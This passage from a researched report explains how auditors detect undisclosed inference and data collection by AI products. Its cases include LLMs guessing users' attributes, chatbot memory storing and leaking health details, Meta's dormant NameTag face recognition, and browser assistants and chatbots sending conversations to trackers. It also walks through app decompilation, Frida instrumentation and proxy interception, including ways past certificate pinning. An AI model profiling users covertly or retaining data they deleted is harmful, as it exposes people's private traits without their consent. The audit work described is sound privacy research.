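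The model got all three attributes right for 23% of the X users from names alone and for 49% from the whole profile. GPT-5 also beat older programs trained for the task, guessing sex from usernames with 91% accuracy, compared with 84% and 78% for the older programs. But the X figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. Yang and colleagues left out people whose sex or race was unclear, and their annotators judged race mainly from selfies, so the 85% partly measures whether the model and the annotators formed the same impression of a face.

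The ChatGPT study reports weaker results and gives more detail about the model's errors. The model put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It identified gender correctly for 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it classified 165 of the 360 women as men. Its written explanations followed a few stereotypes, treating technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. Brazilians were easier to identify because they wrote in Portuguese. Llama-3.3 is well behind the best current models, and Zaman and Garimella acknowledge that stronger ones might infer more.

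A correct guess may depend on very few posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could infer the age and sex of 208 real Reddit users from their 93,591 comments, after direct statements of either were removed. The single-prompt method of Staab and colleagues, run with GPT-4o, scored 92%, although it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for it. A range of ages counted as correct if it contained the true age. GraphProfiler's own method scored 85% and also listed the posts behind each guess, typically about 3% of a user's history. From those posts alone, a model recovered the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. A user who knew which posts these were could therefore lower the risk by rewriting them.

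### Guesses from photos and voices

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, compared two general-purpose models, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, with systems built to locate photos. On 5,000 street-level images, the specialised system PLONK named the right country for 74%, Gemini for 66% and GPT for 58%.

That ranking was misleading because 98% of the full benchmark's test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data that the specialised systems learned from or searched. These systems were partly recognising the photographer, perhaps from the camera or shooting habits, rather than the place. When the researchers kept each photographer's pictures in either the test set or that data, but not both, PLONK's score fell to 47%. The two general models, which use no such data, kept their scores and moved into first and second place.

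The same thing happened with 4,536 Flickr photos. Gemini located 24% of them to within a kilometre and GPT 17%, which random guessing would almost never do. The best specialised system dropped from 33% to 12% once the researchers removed the test photographers' pictures from its database. A provider relying on the usual rankings would have underestimated its own model relative to the specialised ones.

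Models can reliably infer a speaker's sex from voice but, so far, not much else. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on eight speaker attributes, using 22,064 audio clips, mostly from public lectures. Nine open-source models averaged 93% accuracy on sex. No model was right about the speaker's health more than half the time. On income, the best model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, reached 61%, and the second best, MERaLION, reached 52%.

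The researchers also asked the questions with empty audio. MERaLION's answers were almost the same with and without a voice, so its 52% on income probably reflects its default answer more than anything in the audio. Qwen3-Omni-Flash did change its answers when it received real audio.

Refusals make the scores harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues counted them as wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio scored only 4% on sex, but it declined 63% of the questions, so its score is a poor measure of what it can detect. An instruction not to infer personal attributes made six other models refuse nearly every question about income, but they still answered 99% of those about sex.

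Two other tests give reason for caution about age guesses. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), which sorted speakers into three age groups, Google's Gemini-3-Pro was right 76% of the time, compared with 95% for humans. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) used classifiers built for the task, which scored 0.99 on sex, while a random guesser that knew the size of each group scored 0.55. On age, the classifiers scored about 0.84 and the random guesser scored 0.71.

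### From a guess to a stored profile

With memory, a guess that a chatbot makes in one conversation can affect later ones. In ChatGPT, the model can call a tool named "bio" while answering to save a short note about the user to the account, and later conversations can draw on these notes. OpenAI describes the feature publicly and lets users review and delete entries, so memory itself is not a hidden capability. It is less clear what ChatGPT's memory stores and whether users can see all of it.

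*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 volunteers' ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request from the user. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of the volunteers, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to store sensitive details unless the user asked. About half of the entries described the user's state of mind, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. 84% of the entries came directly from what the user had written, and the rest may reflect inference or error.

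Even an accurate note can mislead without its context. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that ChatGPT's memory turned one-off questions about symptoms into permanent descriptions of the person. One entry recorded that the user was receiving outpatient treatment for opioid addiction.

Users may also be unable to see or remove everything a chatbot has stored about them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) created two fictional people with unusual personal details, mentioned those details in conversations with five chatbots, and then asked about them in new sessions. On average, direct questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the 83 details than the list of memories visible to the user. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude. After the researchers deleted everything, direct questions still recovered 27% of the details from ChatGPT, 24% from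 Copilot and 13% from Replika, but less than 1% from Claude and Gemini. In a separate test, Gemini put stored details into emails to other people, leaking 59 of the 83 at least once. Two invented people are a small sample, and the providers may have changed their systems since the tests in June and July 2026.

Any of these notes could include a model's guess about its user, which would turn a latent capability into a stored, undisclosed inference. Wrong guesses would persist too, so a 50-year-old whom the model once took for 30 could get answers or advertisements meant for a 30-year-old for months without learning why.

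### Does an ability that nobody uses matter?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still argue that an ability harms nobody until someone uses it. People guess strangers' ages all the time, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that inference makes personalised assistants useful. A guess may also reveal less than it seems to. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) studied attacks that try to extract people's private attributes from models trained on their records. It found that filling in the missing value from patterns in the population worked at least as well as several of the attacks. On this view, a model that guesses someone's income from their job is using what it learned about jobs in general, not leaking a secret about that person.

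The sceptic is right that a model's ability to infer something is not evidence that anyone uses it. But a guess based only on population patterns still harms someone who loses a job offer or sees a higher price because of it. Zaman and Garimella argue that the model exposes people who fit its stereotypes and misreads those who don't, such as the women in their study whom it took for men.

The objection is also weak because profiling has become much cheaper. Profiling thousands of strangers used to require paying people to read their posts, and a general-purpose model removes most of that expense. The provider needs only a short instruction, as with the filter app's caption writer. Users are poorly placed to protect themselves because they struggle to predict what a model can infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) surveyed 240 Americans, who did only a little better than chance at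 judging what a model could infer from a piece of text. The ability is therefore a good reason to run paired tests on a product and to ask its provider what it does with such guesses.

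## What does inspecting the software on a device reveal?

An on-device model is easier to examine than one on a server, because the model file is on a phone that a researcher can buy and take apart. Researchers can establish what an app contains and computes by reading its code and files (static analysis) and by observing or triggering the program as it runs (dynamic analysis). They can rarely tell from this why the provider included what they find.

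### How an inspection works

The invented photo-filter app has a face model that finds the eyes and mouth and also estimates age. An analyst with an Android phone and a computer could discover this in five steps.

1. Unpack the app. An Android app is a compressed archive that ordinary tools can open. It holds compiled code, images, the text for each screen and often the model files. A decompiler turns the compiled code back into something close to what the programmers wrote. West and colleagues, who extracted the models from two social media apps, used the decompilers JADX and Ghidra. Ghidra is a free tool from the US National Security Agency.
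2. Search for model files and telling names. A model file usually records the shape of its input and output, such as a small colour image in and a few numbers out. Developers often replace the names of functions with meaningless letters, but other text tends to survive, including the names of libraries and the messages that appear on screen. Searching for "face" or "age" takes minutes.
3. Trace what calls the model. The analyst works backwards from the model to the code that loads it, and from there to the button or event that triggers that code. A check on a feature flag along the way means that the function runs only if the provider's remote setting allows it. In the filter app, the analyst might find that the code reads the positions of the eyes and mouth and ignores the age.
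4. Run the function on a test input. This usually requires a rooted phone, meaning one whose owner has taken full control of the operating system. A tool called Frida can then insert the analyst's own code into the running app, to record what goes into and out of a function or to call the function directly. Photos of people of known ages would show whether the model's number really is an age.
5. Watch what the app writes to disk. The analyst compares the app's private folder before and after an action. If the app encrypts its files, the analyst can try to read the data in memory first.

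If the analyst had to call the age-estimation function by hand or change a flag to make it run, the test shows only that the app can estimate age, not that it does so in ordinary use.

### NameTag in Meta's glasses app

Meta AI is the phone app for Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses, and people have downloaded it to more than 50 million phones. On 4 June 2026, Mehrotra and Cameron revealed in the technology magazine WIRED that Meta had been adding a face-recognition system to the app over several updates (*Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses to Millions of Phones*, 2026). Meta called the system NameTag internally and never switched it on for users. According to WIRED, much of it was in the app as early as January 2026.

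The New York Times had already reported in February, based on internal documents, that Meta was developing face recognition for the glasses and might launch it that year. One memo reportedly proposed launching during a "dynamic political environment", when privacy campaigners would be busy with other things. Meta said it had made no final decision, but the code showed that the work was much further along than that statement suggested.

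Several code libraries in Meta's smart glasses app had names that openly referred to face recognition. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* describes three models in the app. The first detected faces in an image from the glasses, the second cropped them, and the third turned each into a faceprint. Meta designed the system to compare this faceprint with others in a database on the user's phone and show a "Person recognized" alert if it found a match.

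Each faceprint consisted of 2,048 numbers, according to the digital rights group EFF. Software commonly compares two faceprints by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products, after scaling each list so that its squares add up to 1. The result is close to 1 for two similar faces. For example, with only three numbers per face:

| | Faceprint | Score against the stored faceprint |
|---|---|---|
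| Stored faceprint of a friend | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | |
| New image of the friend | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Image of a stranger | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the software would recognise the friend and reject the stranger. With a lower threshold, it would miss fewer friends but mistake more strangers for friends.

A faceprint of 2,048 numbers, at four bytes each, takes up about 8 kilobytes, so faceprints for 10,000 people would fit in about 80 megabytes. The phone's storage would therefore not have limited NameTag to a wearer's close friends. WIRED also found that the database could receive updates from Meta, so the company might have been able to add faces the wearer had not chosen.

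When the system did not recognise a face, it would crop the image, index it and keep it in a folder on the phone for later processing. This is probably the most worrying part of the design for bystanders, because someone who had never used a Meta product could have their image and faceprint on a stranger's phone. The app might be able to name them later if the database gained a matching entry. Meta would not say how long the app would keep these files or whether it would ever send them to the company's servers.

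### Confirming the finding

EFF's technical team, the Threat Lab, found the same code in its own static analysis, which makes an error by WIRED unlikely. EFF described the code as "present and active, though not yet exposed to consumers". The word "active" is misleading, because reading an app's files can't show that a function is running on customers' phones, and WIRED reported that NameTag was dormant.

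The independent researcher Buchodi tested NameTag with the face of the philosopher Michel Foucault. According to EFF, the researcher connected a phone to a computer in debug mode, a setting meant for developers, and used a few commands to add the face to the app's database by hand. The system then recognised it. This is good evidence that the parts of NameTag worked together, and that Meta had shipped more than leftovers from an abandoned experiment.

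The test did not show that an ordinary owner of the glasses could use NameTag, because the researcher had to add the face with developer commands. It also did not show that Meta had put anyone's face in the database or that the app had sent a faceprint to the company. Foucault died in 1984, so the software can only have matched pictures of him, although EFF's summary makes the test sound like a trial on the street by saying that the glasses detected the face when it came into view. One match with a picture does not show how often the system would recognise a living person across a room or mistake one stranger for another.

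### Meta's reply and the removal

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, replied that "the feature does not exist", so in his view the company had nothing to explain about how it worked. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the article "incredibly misleading". Stone had a point if a feature is something customers can use, since WIRED had itself reported that users could not reach NameTag. But his reply is hard to defend as a description of the software, because the app contained the models, the matching code and the text of the alert. He also left WIRED's most important questions unanswered, such as whether Meta had already created the database of faces.

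On 5 June, a day after the article, Meta released a version of the app without the face-recognition libraries, the matching code, the alert or the folder for unrecognised faces. EFF found the models and databases were also gone. WIRED found only a few fragments left, including a label in an internal menu and a link meant to open a recognised person's profile. Stone later called the feature "purely exploratory" and said Meta had not decided what to do with it.

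Meta did not say whether it had planned the removal before the article appeared. The timing suggests that publicity caused it, but comparing two versions of an app can't rule out a coincidence. The removal also applied only to the app, and Meta did not tell WIRED what had happened to any data from its internal tests. Meta could restore the code in a later update.

WIRED later found traces of a second face-recognition system, from an outside supplier. *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* describes a licence from Rank One Computing, a Denver company that gets about 80% of its revenue from government clients. The licence was for a test version of the Meta AI app. It allowed up to 10 million faceprints and covered software that checks whether a camera is seeing a real person rather than a photo or a mask. The version of the app that Meta released to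 the public in early June still contained dormant routines for loading the licence and starting Rank One's software. Meta removed them on 5 June along with NameTag.

The code alone would have shown only that someone at Meta had tried Rank One's software. WIRED separately obtained the licence, which linked the trial to a test version and allowed up to ten million faceprints. That limit doesn't show that Meta held that many or intended to. Neither company would discuss the arrangement.

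### The lawsuit over NameTag

On 4 September 2026 two fathers, Francisco Alvarez of Illinois and Jeremy Wahl of California, and their children sued Meta in a federal court in Illinois. They allege that Meta used photos from Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag without people's consent. According to their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), the suit makes a similar claim about Meta's image-generating models Emu and Muse Image, and relies mainly on Illinois's biometric privacy law. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States whose picture someone has uploaded to Facebook or Instagram since September 2021, and people whose images users submitted to Meta's generative models.

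The plaintiffs seek $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Meta told WIRED that the suit was "without merit" and that the company had been open about how it uses people's information to build AI, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. Meta has said that it is not building a central database of faces, according to *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) by Sumsub, an identity-verification company. When Sumsub published the article on 9 September, the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

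Inspecting the app confirms the complaint's claim that NameTag could turn a face into a faceprint, which Meta can hardly dispute now that others have read the code. It does not support the claim about training photos, because a trained model is a large file of numbers that doesn't list the pictures used to produce it. The plaintiffs would need Meta's internal records to prove that claim, and a court can order the company to hand them over.

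The complaint also alleges that NameTag would have compared new faces with biometric information that Meta had stored from Facebook and Instagram. WIRED found that NameTag compared them with a database on the phone. Both could be true if Meta meant to fill the phone's database from its own collection. The update mechanism would have allowed that, but nobody has shown that it happened.

### Models that were running in Instagram and TikTok

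Unlike NameTag, the models that West and colleagues examined were already running. The researchers rooted a Pixel 4 phone, decompiled Instagram and TikTok, searched the code for words related to machine learning, and used Frida to watch the functions they found. Searching the static code wasn't enough for TikTok, because the app defines some of its functions only while it runs. So they watched a function they knew from earlier work, through which the app passes the model's results.

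| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| When the model runs | All the time the app's camera is open, even with no filter on | When the user selects an image for a Reel, even if they never upload it |
| What it outputs | An estimate of age, and a probability that the person is male | Scores from 0 to 1 for more than 500 concepts |
| What the researchers learned about the output's destination | The app writes it to an encrypted file | Nothing |

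TikTok's model closely resembles the one in the invented filter app, except that it doesn't need a filter. The researchers read both companies' privacy policies and could not confidently match any passage to either model. Both are therefore good candidates for undisclosed inference, although Instagram's scores describe the whole picture and only some concern the person in it.

The purpose of the outputs remains unknown. Both apps check for a rooted phone when someone signs in, and the researchers could not get past the check. Other protections covered the code that downloads the models and other important parts of the apps. The models themselves had no such protection, so the researchers could study them. The models could have innocent uses. One participant noticed a score for nudity in Instagram's output and guessed that the app used the model to screen images. That is plausible, since a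 company has good reason to check a picture before anyone posts it, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

### What users made of the models

Before showing the 21 interviewees the models, West and colleagues asked them when Instagram analyses a photo. They could choose any of four moments, ranging from opening the photo to after posting it. Ten people chose all four. Of the other eleven, only one chose opening the photo. Another reasoned that the company would not receive a photo he had not posted, because it was still on his device. The photo may well have stayed there, but an on-device model can analyse it without uploading it.

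The participants objected to the two models for different reasons. TikTok's felt creepy because it ran without them doing anything, and one man recalled using his phone in the shower. Instagram's felt less intrusive because they had to pick a picture first, but 19 of the 21 found its output random. Ten preferred TikTok's model and seven preferred Instagram's. Many could at least guess why TikTok would want to know their age and gender, and some were reassured by how little data its model produced.

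Only some people found on-device processing reassuring. Of the eleven who discussed it, five said it would change their attitude to the models and six said it would not. One sceptic said he would assume the worst without proof of where the data went. Telling users that their data stays on the phone may therefore do little to reassure those who already distrust the company, unless outsiders can check the claim.

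Two weeks after the last interview, 17 of the participants answered a follow-up survey. Eight said they had changed their behaviour, including four who had told the interviewers they wouldn't. Some used the apps less, and one woman denied TikTok access to her camera and microphone. That would stop TikTok's model from seeing live camera images, but a similar step in Instagram would not stop its model from analysing a saved photo that the user selects. The results are self-reported and come from a small, highly educated group, so they suggest only that a demonstration can change some people's habits.

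### What inspection misses

An analyst who inspects a phone cannot examine a model that runs on a server. In the filter app, the analyst can find the code that sends each photo to the caption model, and perhaps the instructions sent with the photo, but nothing beyond that.

An analyst can also miss a model that does run on the phone. An app may download its models after installation, so the original package contains no model file. Apps can also encrypt their code or refuse to run on a rooted phone. As a result, a poorly protected app can look worse than a well-protected one that does the same thing, and finding no face model is much less conclusive than finding one.

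Finding a model in an app does not prove that the app uses it. A company may have bought a large library for one function and never called the others, or abandoned a project without removing its code, as Meta seems to have done with Rank One's routines. An analyst who traces the calls can often tell whether any path leads to the model. But if the path runs through a feature flag, the flag may be disabled on the analyst's phone and enabled for a test group in another country, and the provider can change it after the analysis. Each result therefore needs a date, an app version and a description of the account used. Repeated checks help, because a function that stays off through many versions is more likely to be an abandoned experiment than an imminent launch. But NameTag was in the app for about five months while Meta was reportedly considering launching it, so a long delay does not rule out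 a launch.

Researchers also face legal risks. Terms of service often forbid users to decompile an app or interfere with how it runs, and a company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. The EU's software directive prevents contracts from removing a lawful user's right to observe and test a program, but it permits decompiling only for narrower purposes. In the United States, an exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks covers good-faith testing for security flaws, but an undisclosed age estimate is not obviously a security flaw. A newspaper or large campaign group can get legal advice and accept some risk, while a student working alone may decide not to publish.

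Public inspection may also encourage providers to make their systems harder to inspect. The discovery of NameTag embarrassed Meta because the company had put the system on phones that anyone could examine. To avoid similar attention, a provider could encrypt its models more thoroughly or move them to its own servers. Moving them would be worse for users, because their photos would have to leave the phone to be analysed.

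## What does a product's network traffic reveal?

Network traffic analysis relies on the device owner's control of the network connection. If a product sends a photo or a question to a server, the data has to leave through that connection.

### Putting a proxy in the middle

Nearly all apps and websites encrypt their traffic with HTTPS. Someone who records the traffic on a home Wi-Fi network can see which servers a phone contacts, when, and roughly how much data it sends, but not the content. To read the content, an auditor routes the traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the product and the server and appears to each as the other.

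HTTPS normally prevents a proxy from reading a product's traffic. Before sending anything, a browser or app checks the server's certificate, a digital document that identifies the server and is signed by an authority the device trusts. The proxy has no genuine certificate for the provider's server, so it creates one and signs it itself. That certificate would normally fail the check, but an auditor who owns the device can add the proxy to the device's list of trusted authorities. The product then encrypts its data for the proxy, which decrypts it, saves a copy, encrypts it again and sends it to the provider's server.

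For the invented filter app, the auditor would:

1. Start a proxy, such as the free program mitmproxy, on a computer and route the phone's traffic through it.
2. Install the proxy's certificate on the phone.
3. Create an account with a made-up name and email address, which are easy to search for later.
4. Do one thing at a time (open the app, apply a filter, ask for a caption) and note when.
5. Sort the recorded requests by recipient, content and trigger.

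The result might look like this:

| Recipient | Content | Trigger | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's server | The photo | The user asks for a caption | Expected, because the caption model runs there |
| A crash-report company | Phone model and app version | The app opens | Routine |
| An advertising company | "age: 34" and an advertising ID | The camera opens | Undisclosed collection, and evidence of an age estimate if the user never entered an age |

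Finding the recipient takes some research, because web addresses don't always name their owners. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) used a list from the search company DuckDuckGo to match addresses to companies, and a list from the privacy company Disconnect to identify which companies do advertising or analytics.

A product may compress or encode text before sending it, which makes the text harder to find in the product's traffic. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) decompressed the recorded data and searched it for each item in dozens of forms, including hashes. The hash function SHA-256, for example, always turns the same email address into the same string of 64 characters, so an auditor who knows the address can compute the string and look for it. Advertising companies can also use the string to recognise one person on many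 websites, so hashing an address does not make its owner anonymous.

### Nine AI browser assistants

An AI browser assistant is an extension (a small program added to a browser) that answers questions about whatever page is open. It can therefore read pages that only a logged-in user should see. Vekaria and colleagues audited nine assistants for Google Chrome: ChatGPT for Google, Copilot: AI Assistant, Harpa, MaxAI, Merlin, Monica, Perplexity, Sider and TinaMind.

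The researchers began each test with a clean browser profile and, where possible, a new account. They visited up to 20 websites with each assistant. Half were public, such as CNN, Wikipedia and Amazon. The other half required a login and included a university health portal, Gmail, a bank and the US tax authority. On each site they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then to answer a question about it.

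Most of the assistants relied on models on a server, so users who ask for a summary should expect the page's text to leave the browser. But some assistants sent much more than the question required. *Big Help or Big Brother?*, UC Davis' article about the study, describes a test on a health portal in which some extensions sent the full page, including medical history and diagnoses, regardless of the question. Merlin also sent what users had typed into forms, and the researchers found a Social Security number from a tax form in its traffic.

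Perplexity instead sent the page's address to its own server, which fetched the page. Because that server was not logged in as the user, it received only what any stranger would see. This protects a medical record behind a login, though Perplexity still learns which page the user was reading.

Some assistants also acted without a request. In an early preprint, Vekaria and colleagues report that Sider and Copilot generated an answer whenever the user ran a Google search, even if the user had not opened the assistant. Monica, Sider and Merlin sent the search results to their own servers along with the query. The researchers did not find any assistant monitoring ordinary scrolling and clicking while it was idle.

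The preprint also lists what each extension declared in the Chrome Web Store. Merlin declared that it handled personal information and location, but not website content, so its collection of page text and form entries was fairly clearly undisclosed. Harpa's case is less clear. The researchers accuse it of contradicting its own statement that it did not collect user data, but they also record that its store entry declared that it handled website content.

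Five of the nine sent data to outside companies:

| Assistant | Recipient | What it sent |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Google Analytics | Users' questions word for word, and chat identifiers |
| Sider | Google Analytics | Chat identifiers |
| TinaMind | Google Analytics, at an address under google.com | Chat identifiers |
| Harpa and MaxAI | Mixpanel, an analytics company | Page addresses, and events such as asking a question |

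The address matters in TinaMind's case because a browser can attach a person's existing google.com cookies to the request. These small files identify the browser and could link the chat to a Google account. UC Davis describes Mixpanel as a service that can replay everything on a user's screen, but the traffic described in the preprint contained events and identifiers, which are weaker evidence than a screen recording.

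### Had the assistants built a profile?

Network traffic shows what an assistant sends, but not what its provider remembers. To test what providers remember, the researchers posed as a rich millennial man from southern California who liked horse riding. They chose an unusual hobby so that an assistant would be unlikely to suggest it by chance.

They revealed his location, age, gender, wealth and interests in three ways. In the search test, they typed statements about him into Google. In the browsing test, they visited ten pages that hinted at these attributes, such as listings for expensive vintage cars, but did not use the assistant. In the summary test, they visited the same pages and asked the assistant to summarise each one.

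After each test they asked yes-or-no questions such as "Am I rich?" They then asked for three holiday activities and checked whether any involved horses. They repeated these prompts in a new tab, where a correct answer suggests that the assistant kept the information, since in the same tab it can answer by rereading the conversation. They also ran a control without revealing anything, repeated every test three times and used the majority answer.

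Monica and Sider profiled the user on all five attributes and personalised their answers, both in the same tab and in a new one. Harpa personalised its answers only in the same tab. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong evidence of profiling or personalisation. The published summary of the results does not put ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, MaxAI or Merlin in any of these groups.

The control makes some of the yes answers less convincing. In the preprint's results, Monica and Sider already answered yes to the questions about age and interests before the researchers had revealed anything. Their answers didn't change after the browsing test, and they answered yes to all five questions only after the search test. This suggests that they learned about the man from what he typed, not from the pages he visited. The test can't show whether either company stored a profile for advertising or merely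 kept the chat history.

### Chatbots that pass conversations to trackers

Chatbot websites often include code from trackers, companies that record activity on many websites for advertising or statistics. Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 popular chatbots by sending each the query "pregnancy test near me", which reveals something about the user's health and asks for a location.

Seventeen of the 20 products shared some information with at least one outside company, but that figure overstates the problem because it includes routine services such as error reporting. A more useful figure is the 15 that sent outsiders the address or identifier of the conversation. Such an identifier does not reveal the text, but it lets the recipient connect several events to one chat.

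Three chatbots, ChatOn, Genspark and SeaArt, sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity. Clarity offers session replay, which records what appears on a visitor's screen for the website's staff to watch later. All three chatbots' privacy policies named some outside recipients but left out Clarity. This omission is the study's clearest evidence of undisclosed collection.

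Claude and Mistral sent the user's name and email address to Intercom, which supplies their customer-support chat window, as soon as the page loaded, even if the user never opened the window. Claude's policy listed many of its outside recipients and the data they receive, so it gave users better notice than ChatOn's did.

Private chats were much safer. In the seven chatbots that offered them, the researchers found no conversation content or identifying details being sent to outsiders. However, they started recording only after the private chat had begun, so the result does not cover the page load before it.

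In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, including 17 for education, health or legal advice. They created accounts, asked an ordinary question and a more sensitive one, and switched between the two conversations. They accepted every cookie request and ran all tests from the eastern United States.

| | General chatbots (25) | Education, health and legal chatbots (17) |
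|---|---|---|
| Sent the conversation's title to a tracker | 13 | 8 |
| Sent the user's exact question to a tracker | 4 | 5 |
| Leaked a conversation and also sent the email address to an outside company | 11 | 8 |
| Sent the conversation and the email address to the same company | 8 | 7 |
| Average share of requests that went to trackers | 22% | 40% |

(The figures for leaks from specialised chatbots count iAsk twice, because the researchers tested its companion mode separately.)

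The fourth row matters most for users, because a company that receives both the title and the email address can attach a name to a medical or legal question. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent both to Meta and ByteDance in a single request. Other sites sent them separately but with the same cookie or other identifier. On others, including Kimi and PolyBuzz, the researchers found no shared identifier, so the recipient would have to guess from clues such as the internet address. The study shows that recipients could make these links, but not whether they did.

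### Why the trackers receive so much

Bekos and colleagues traced the leaks to their cause using a modified browser that logs each piece of data a script reads. A chatbot usually gives each conversation its own page, with a short title based on the question, and tracking scripts routinely read page titles. On a shoe shop's website, the title shows that someone looked at running shoes, but on a chatbot it can reveal that someone asked about their immigration status.

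You.com put the user's question in the page address, which advertising scripts collect. Each time a user asked a question, the site sent Google an average of 92 requests containing it.

To find the triggers, the researchers retested nine of the leaking chatbots, trying five actions separately: asking a question, switching to an older conversation, deleting one, scrolling, and clicking something unrelated. Six leaked as soon as the user asked a question. All nine leaked when the user switched conversations, because the trackers treated this as a visit to a new page. An audit that only asked one question would have missed the leaks in ChatOn, Manus and QuillBot.

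The leaks look more like careless reuse of standard tools than a plan to sell conversations, and they are easy to find and fix. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers by the time of the second experiment, and TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers contacted it. Users have filed class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity over similar sharing.

The two chatbot studies sometimes disagree. In ChatOn's traffic, Jazlan and colleagues found the full question, while Bekos and colleagues found only the title. The site may have changed in the weeks between the tests. The difference may also be because Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the data before searching it, while Bekos and colleagues describe searching for the text in its plain and web-address forms.

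### What a proxy cannot see

Certificate pinning is the most direct defence against a proxy. The app stores a record of the certificate or key it should receive and refuses any other, including one that the phone's owner has chosen to trust, so the auditor sees a failed connection. On a rooted phone, Frida can often disable the check, but this takes skill. Apps on recent versions of Android also ignore user-installed certificates unless the developer allows them. Desktop browsers accept such certificates, which probably helps explain why both chatbot studies tested websites rather than phone apps.

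Certificate pinning also stops criminals who have tricked a phone into trusting a false certificate, so its presence is poor evidence that a company has something to hide.

An app can also encrypt its data before putting it into the HTTPS connection. The proxy then removes only the outer layer of encryption, and the data inside stays unreadable. The auditor still learns the recipient, time and size of each transmission.

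A proxy on the user's side cannot record data passing between servers. Recording the traffic from a GM car would have shown driving data going to the company, but not its sale to Verisk and LexisNexis. An auditor would need contracts, server records or a witness to discover the sale.

A provider can also route a tool's traffic through its own web address, even when another company makes the tool. Jazlan and colleagues found that Microsoft Copilot sends its Clarity data to a copilot.microsoft.com address, and that ChatGPT sent requests to chatgpt.com containing fields associated with two analytics services, Datadog and Statsig. Sorting these requests by recipient classifies them all as harmless. That mistake is small for Copilot, because Microsoft also owns Clarity, but researchers can't tell from ChatGPT's traffic whether OpenAI passed the data on.

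### Smart TVs and the Texas suits

Auditors can learn about automatic content recognition in a smart TV even when they can't read the content of its network traffic. A TV with this feature samples the picture or sound, computes a compact fingerprint from each sample, and compares it with a library to identify what is playing. Manufacturers can use the results to target advertising or sell them to others.

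*Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026) reports that the technology site The Verge asked 11 makers of TVs and streaming devices 17 yes-or-no questions, and seven answered. Samsung, LG and Amazon said that content recognition is off by default, and Roku said the same for the United States. The Verge also reported measurements by Northeastern University, in which Samsung, Roku and Vizio TVs kept sending traffic consistent with content recognition after the user opted out.

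The researchers couldn't confirm what the traffic contained because it was encrypted. Regular messages to a recognition server could carry fingerprints of the screen or just be checks on whether the feature is on. The measurements are a good reason to demand an explanation from the manufacturers, but they don't prove that the opt-out fails.

Similar doubts about LG go back to 2013, when a British blogger found that his LG television was sending data to the company even with the collection of viewing data switched off, according to InternetUA's *Смарт-телевізори стежать за тим, що ви дивитеся* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article on the technology site BGR. In 2017 the FTC and New Jersey's attorney general accused Vizio of recording second by second what people watched on 11 million televisions and selling the data. Vizio had added the feature to older sets through remote updates. It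 paid $2.2 million and had to obtain clear consent.

In 2025 the Texas attorney general sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL, alleging that they had unlawfully collected residents' viewing data. Samsung and LG agreed with the state not to collect the data without express consent and to give viewers clearer information. The cases against Hisense, Sony and TCL were still pending in early July 2026, as was a separate class action that five Samsung owners had filed that year.

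## How does black-box probing of a deployed model work?

A model that runs on a provider's server leaves few traces on a user's device, but anyone with an account can send it questions and study the answers. This kind of black-box probing can help determine whether a model can do something, whether a product does it to ordinary users, and whether the model answering is the one the provider names.

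### From a suspicion to a fair comparison

Suppose the invented filter app shows an advert for its paid version under some captions, and a user suspects that older faces get the advert more often. An auditor could test the claim that when two photos differ only in how old the face looks, the app shows the advert at rates more than five percentage points apart. "The app discriminates against older people" is too vague to test. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) leaves the choice of such a tolerance to whoever commissions the audit. The auditor should write the claim down before collecting any data, because a large enough set of results will contain some difference that looks striking.

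The natural design is a paired test. The auditor collects photos of several hundred people and uses an image editor to make two versions of each photo, one where the person looks 30 and one where they look 60. The background, clothes and request stay the same. The auditor should edit both versions, since an app might otherwise react to traces of the editing software instead of age.

Badly matched pairs can produce a false result. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined tweets in African American English that earlier researchers had paired with "translations" into standard American English. The instructions told translators to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons. Many translators also removed swear words, although the instructions said to keep nearly all of them. Among pairs found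 by searching for common swear words, more than 10% had more swearing in the original than in the translation. A model that responds worse to the originals may therefore be reacting to profanity or informality instead of dialect.

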